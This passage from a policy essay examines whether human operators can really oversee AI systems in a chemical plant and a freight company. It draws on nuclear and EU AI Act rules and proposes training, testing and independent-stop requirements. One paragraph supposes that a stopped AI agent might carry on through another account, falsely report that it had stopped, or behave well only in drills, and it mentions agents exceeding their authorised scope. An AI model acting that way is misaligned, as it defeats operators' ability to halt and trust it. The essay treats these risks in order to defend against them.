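| Revenue | Passes | Doubtful without a rule for all companies |
| AI does not work against operators | Unproven, but its reach is easy to limit | Unproven, and its reach is wide |

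In the United States, the workplace safety regulator requires refresher training for chemical operators at least every three years but does not license them. It normally has to go to court to close a dangerous plant against the owner's wishes. European law is stronger, because authorities must prohibit a major-hazard site from operating if its safety measures are seriously deficient. American freight regulators can take an unsafe driver or truck off the road, but dispatchers need no licence. Bank supervisors' powers come closest to the NRC's, since they can bar individuals from banking and order a bank to stop a practice.

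The condition in the last row of the table matters most where AI agents have goals and can use many tools. Stopping such an agent prevents it from finishing its task, so it might carry on through another account, falsely report that it had stopped, or behave well only when it recognises a drill. In 2026 AI agents exceeded their authorised scope in several incidents, so a company cannot assume that the condition holds.

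Independent manual controls give some protection, even though regulators designed them for a different problem. A wired switch that closes a feed valve works whether the AI is broken or resisting, provided the AI cannot reach the wiring. This is simple enough to arrange in the chemical plant, but freight agents need accounts, messages and payment authority for their ordinary work, and they may have passed tasks to other companies' agents before anyone stops them. The operators must be able to cancel that access from a system the agents cannot use, and the other companies must know to refuse further orders from them.

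### Requirements a company could meet

A regulator could write rules that both companies are able to follow now:

1. The company names the safe state, how long the function can stay in it, and the minimum service that people must then restore.
2. Operators can stop the AI and see the information they need through equipment and accounts that the AI cannot change.
3. The AI cannot alter any limit on which the crew's time margin depends, such as the vessel's temperature or the hours of work each driver holds.
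4. Enough trained people are on duty to provide the minimum service: three per shift at the chemical plant and 20 at the freight company.
5. Each of them has 80 hours of training and tests a year and regularly works with the AI switched off.
6. Once a year an outside examiner gives every crew a scenario it has not seen, with at least one critical task and a time limit.
7. If a crew fails, it retrains before returning to duty. If several fail, the company reduces what the AI does, or automates the fallback, until crews can pass.
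8. Before installing a major update to the AI, the company tries it in the simulator and tells crews what has changed.

The 80 hours are an assumption, and no study supports that exact figure. A regulator could start with it, then adjust it after comparing crews that practise more often with crews that practise less often. Until then, the annual test would matter more.

The rules should not require the freight company to restore full service by hand, because it would only make promises it couldn't keep. Given what happened at Three Mile Island, the rules also should not let operators override every automatic action. For example, once the chemical plant's automatic cooling starts, it should keep running until measurements meet a stated condition.

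### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act already requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which the Act defines mainly by their use. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse a decision. They must also be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The article also mentions the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

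Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the work.

These articles cover several of the eight conditions, including the safe state and a means of intervening, but they set no examination, licence, practice hours or time limit for taking over. They also do not require a company to show, with real crews, that anyone can do what Article 14 describes. The most specific staffing rule applies to some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

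The duties were due to apply to most listed uses from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

The Act's oversight requirement might not apply to either of the worked cases as a whole. The Act's list, as adopted in 2024, covers AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, in managing road traffic and in critical digital infrastructure. Chemical production is not on the list, although the plant's controller might be covered if it were a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment. Freight dispatch could be covered if the agents assign work to drivers based on their behaviour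 or personal traits. The law would then require oversight to protect the drivers, and any benefit to the hospitals waiting for deliveries would be incidental.

### Real control or somebody to blame

Some researchers want to make human oversight more demanding, much as the NRC did after 1979. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) argues that an overseer needs real power over the system, good enough information about the situation, self-control, and intentions that suit the role. Training and tests can help with information and self-control, and independent controls give the overseer power over the system. *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (Johann Laux) recommends limited terms and collective decisions for overseers, because they too can be mistaken or biased. Similar reasoning supports operator licences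 that expire and crews that check their own members.

Ben Green reviewed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are largely unable to perform the oversight the policies expect of them. He also argued that promising human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms. Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would have it justify that use and provide evidence that people can oversee the algorithm.

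Madeleine Clare Elish is more concerned with what happens after an automated system fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), whose cases include Three Mile Island, she compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The nearest person takes the blame, even if that person had little control over the system.

The simulator evidence supports much of this criticism. At Halden, every licensed crew that saw the false valve reading missed its time limit. A licence would not have helped an overseer whose AI system controlled what she saw. The criticism is strongest against duties that depend on a person noticing a problem on a screen.

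This criticism is weaker against the NRC's treatment of credited manual actions. The company must produce evidence before it may rely on its crews, which in one respect is what Green asks for. The company cannot ignore a failed drill if it must then reduce what the AI does. But if it only has to file the result, critics are right to call the drill false assurance, and the grid standard, with its single verification and its training records, is uncomfortably close to this.

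Licensing could make Elish's problem worse, because a company can point to an operator's certificate when it wants to blame her. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by basing personal responsibility on the same evidence. A company could hold an operator responsible for missing an action only if it had shown that trained crews could perform it with the displays, staff and time she had. Otherwise the company would be responsible for the failure. At the freight company, a dispatcher who had to phone drivers because the records had disappeared with the agents would not be to blame for the growing backlog.
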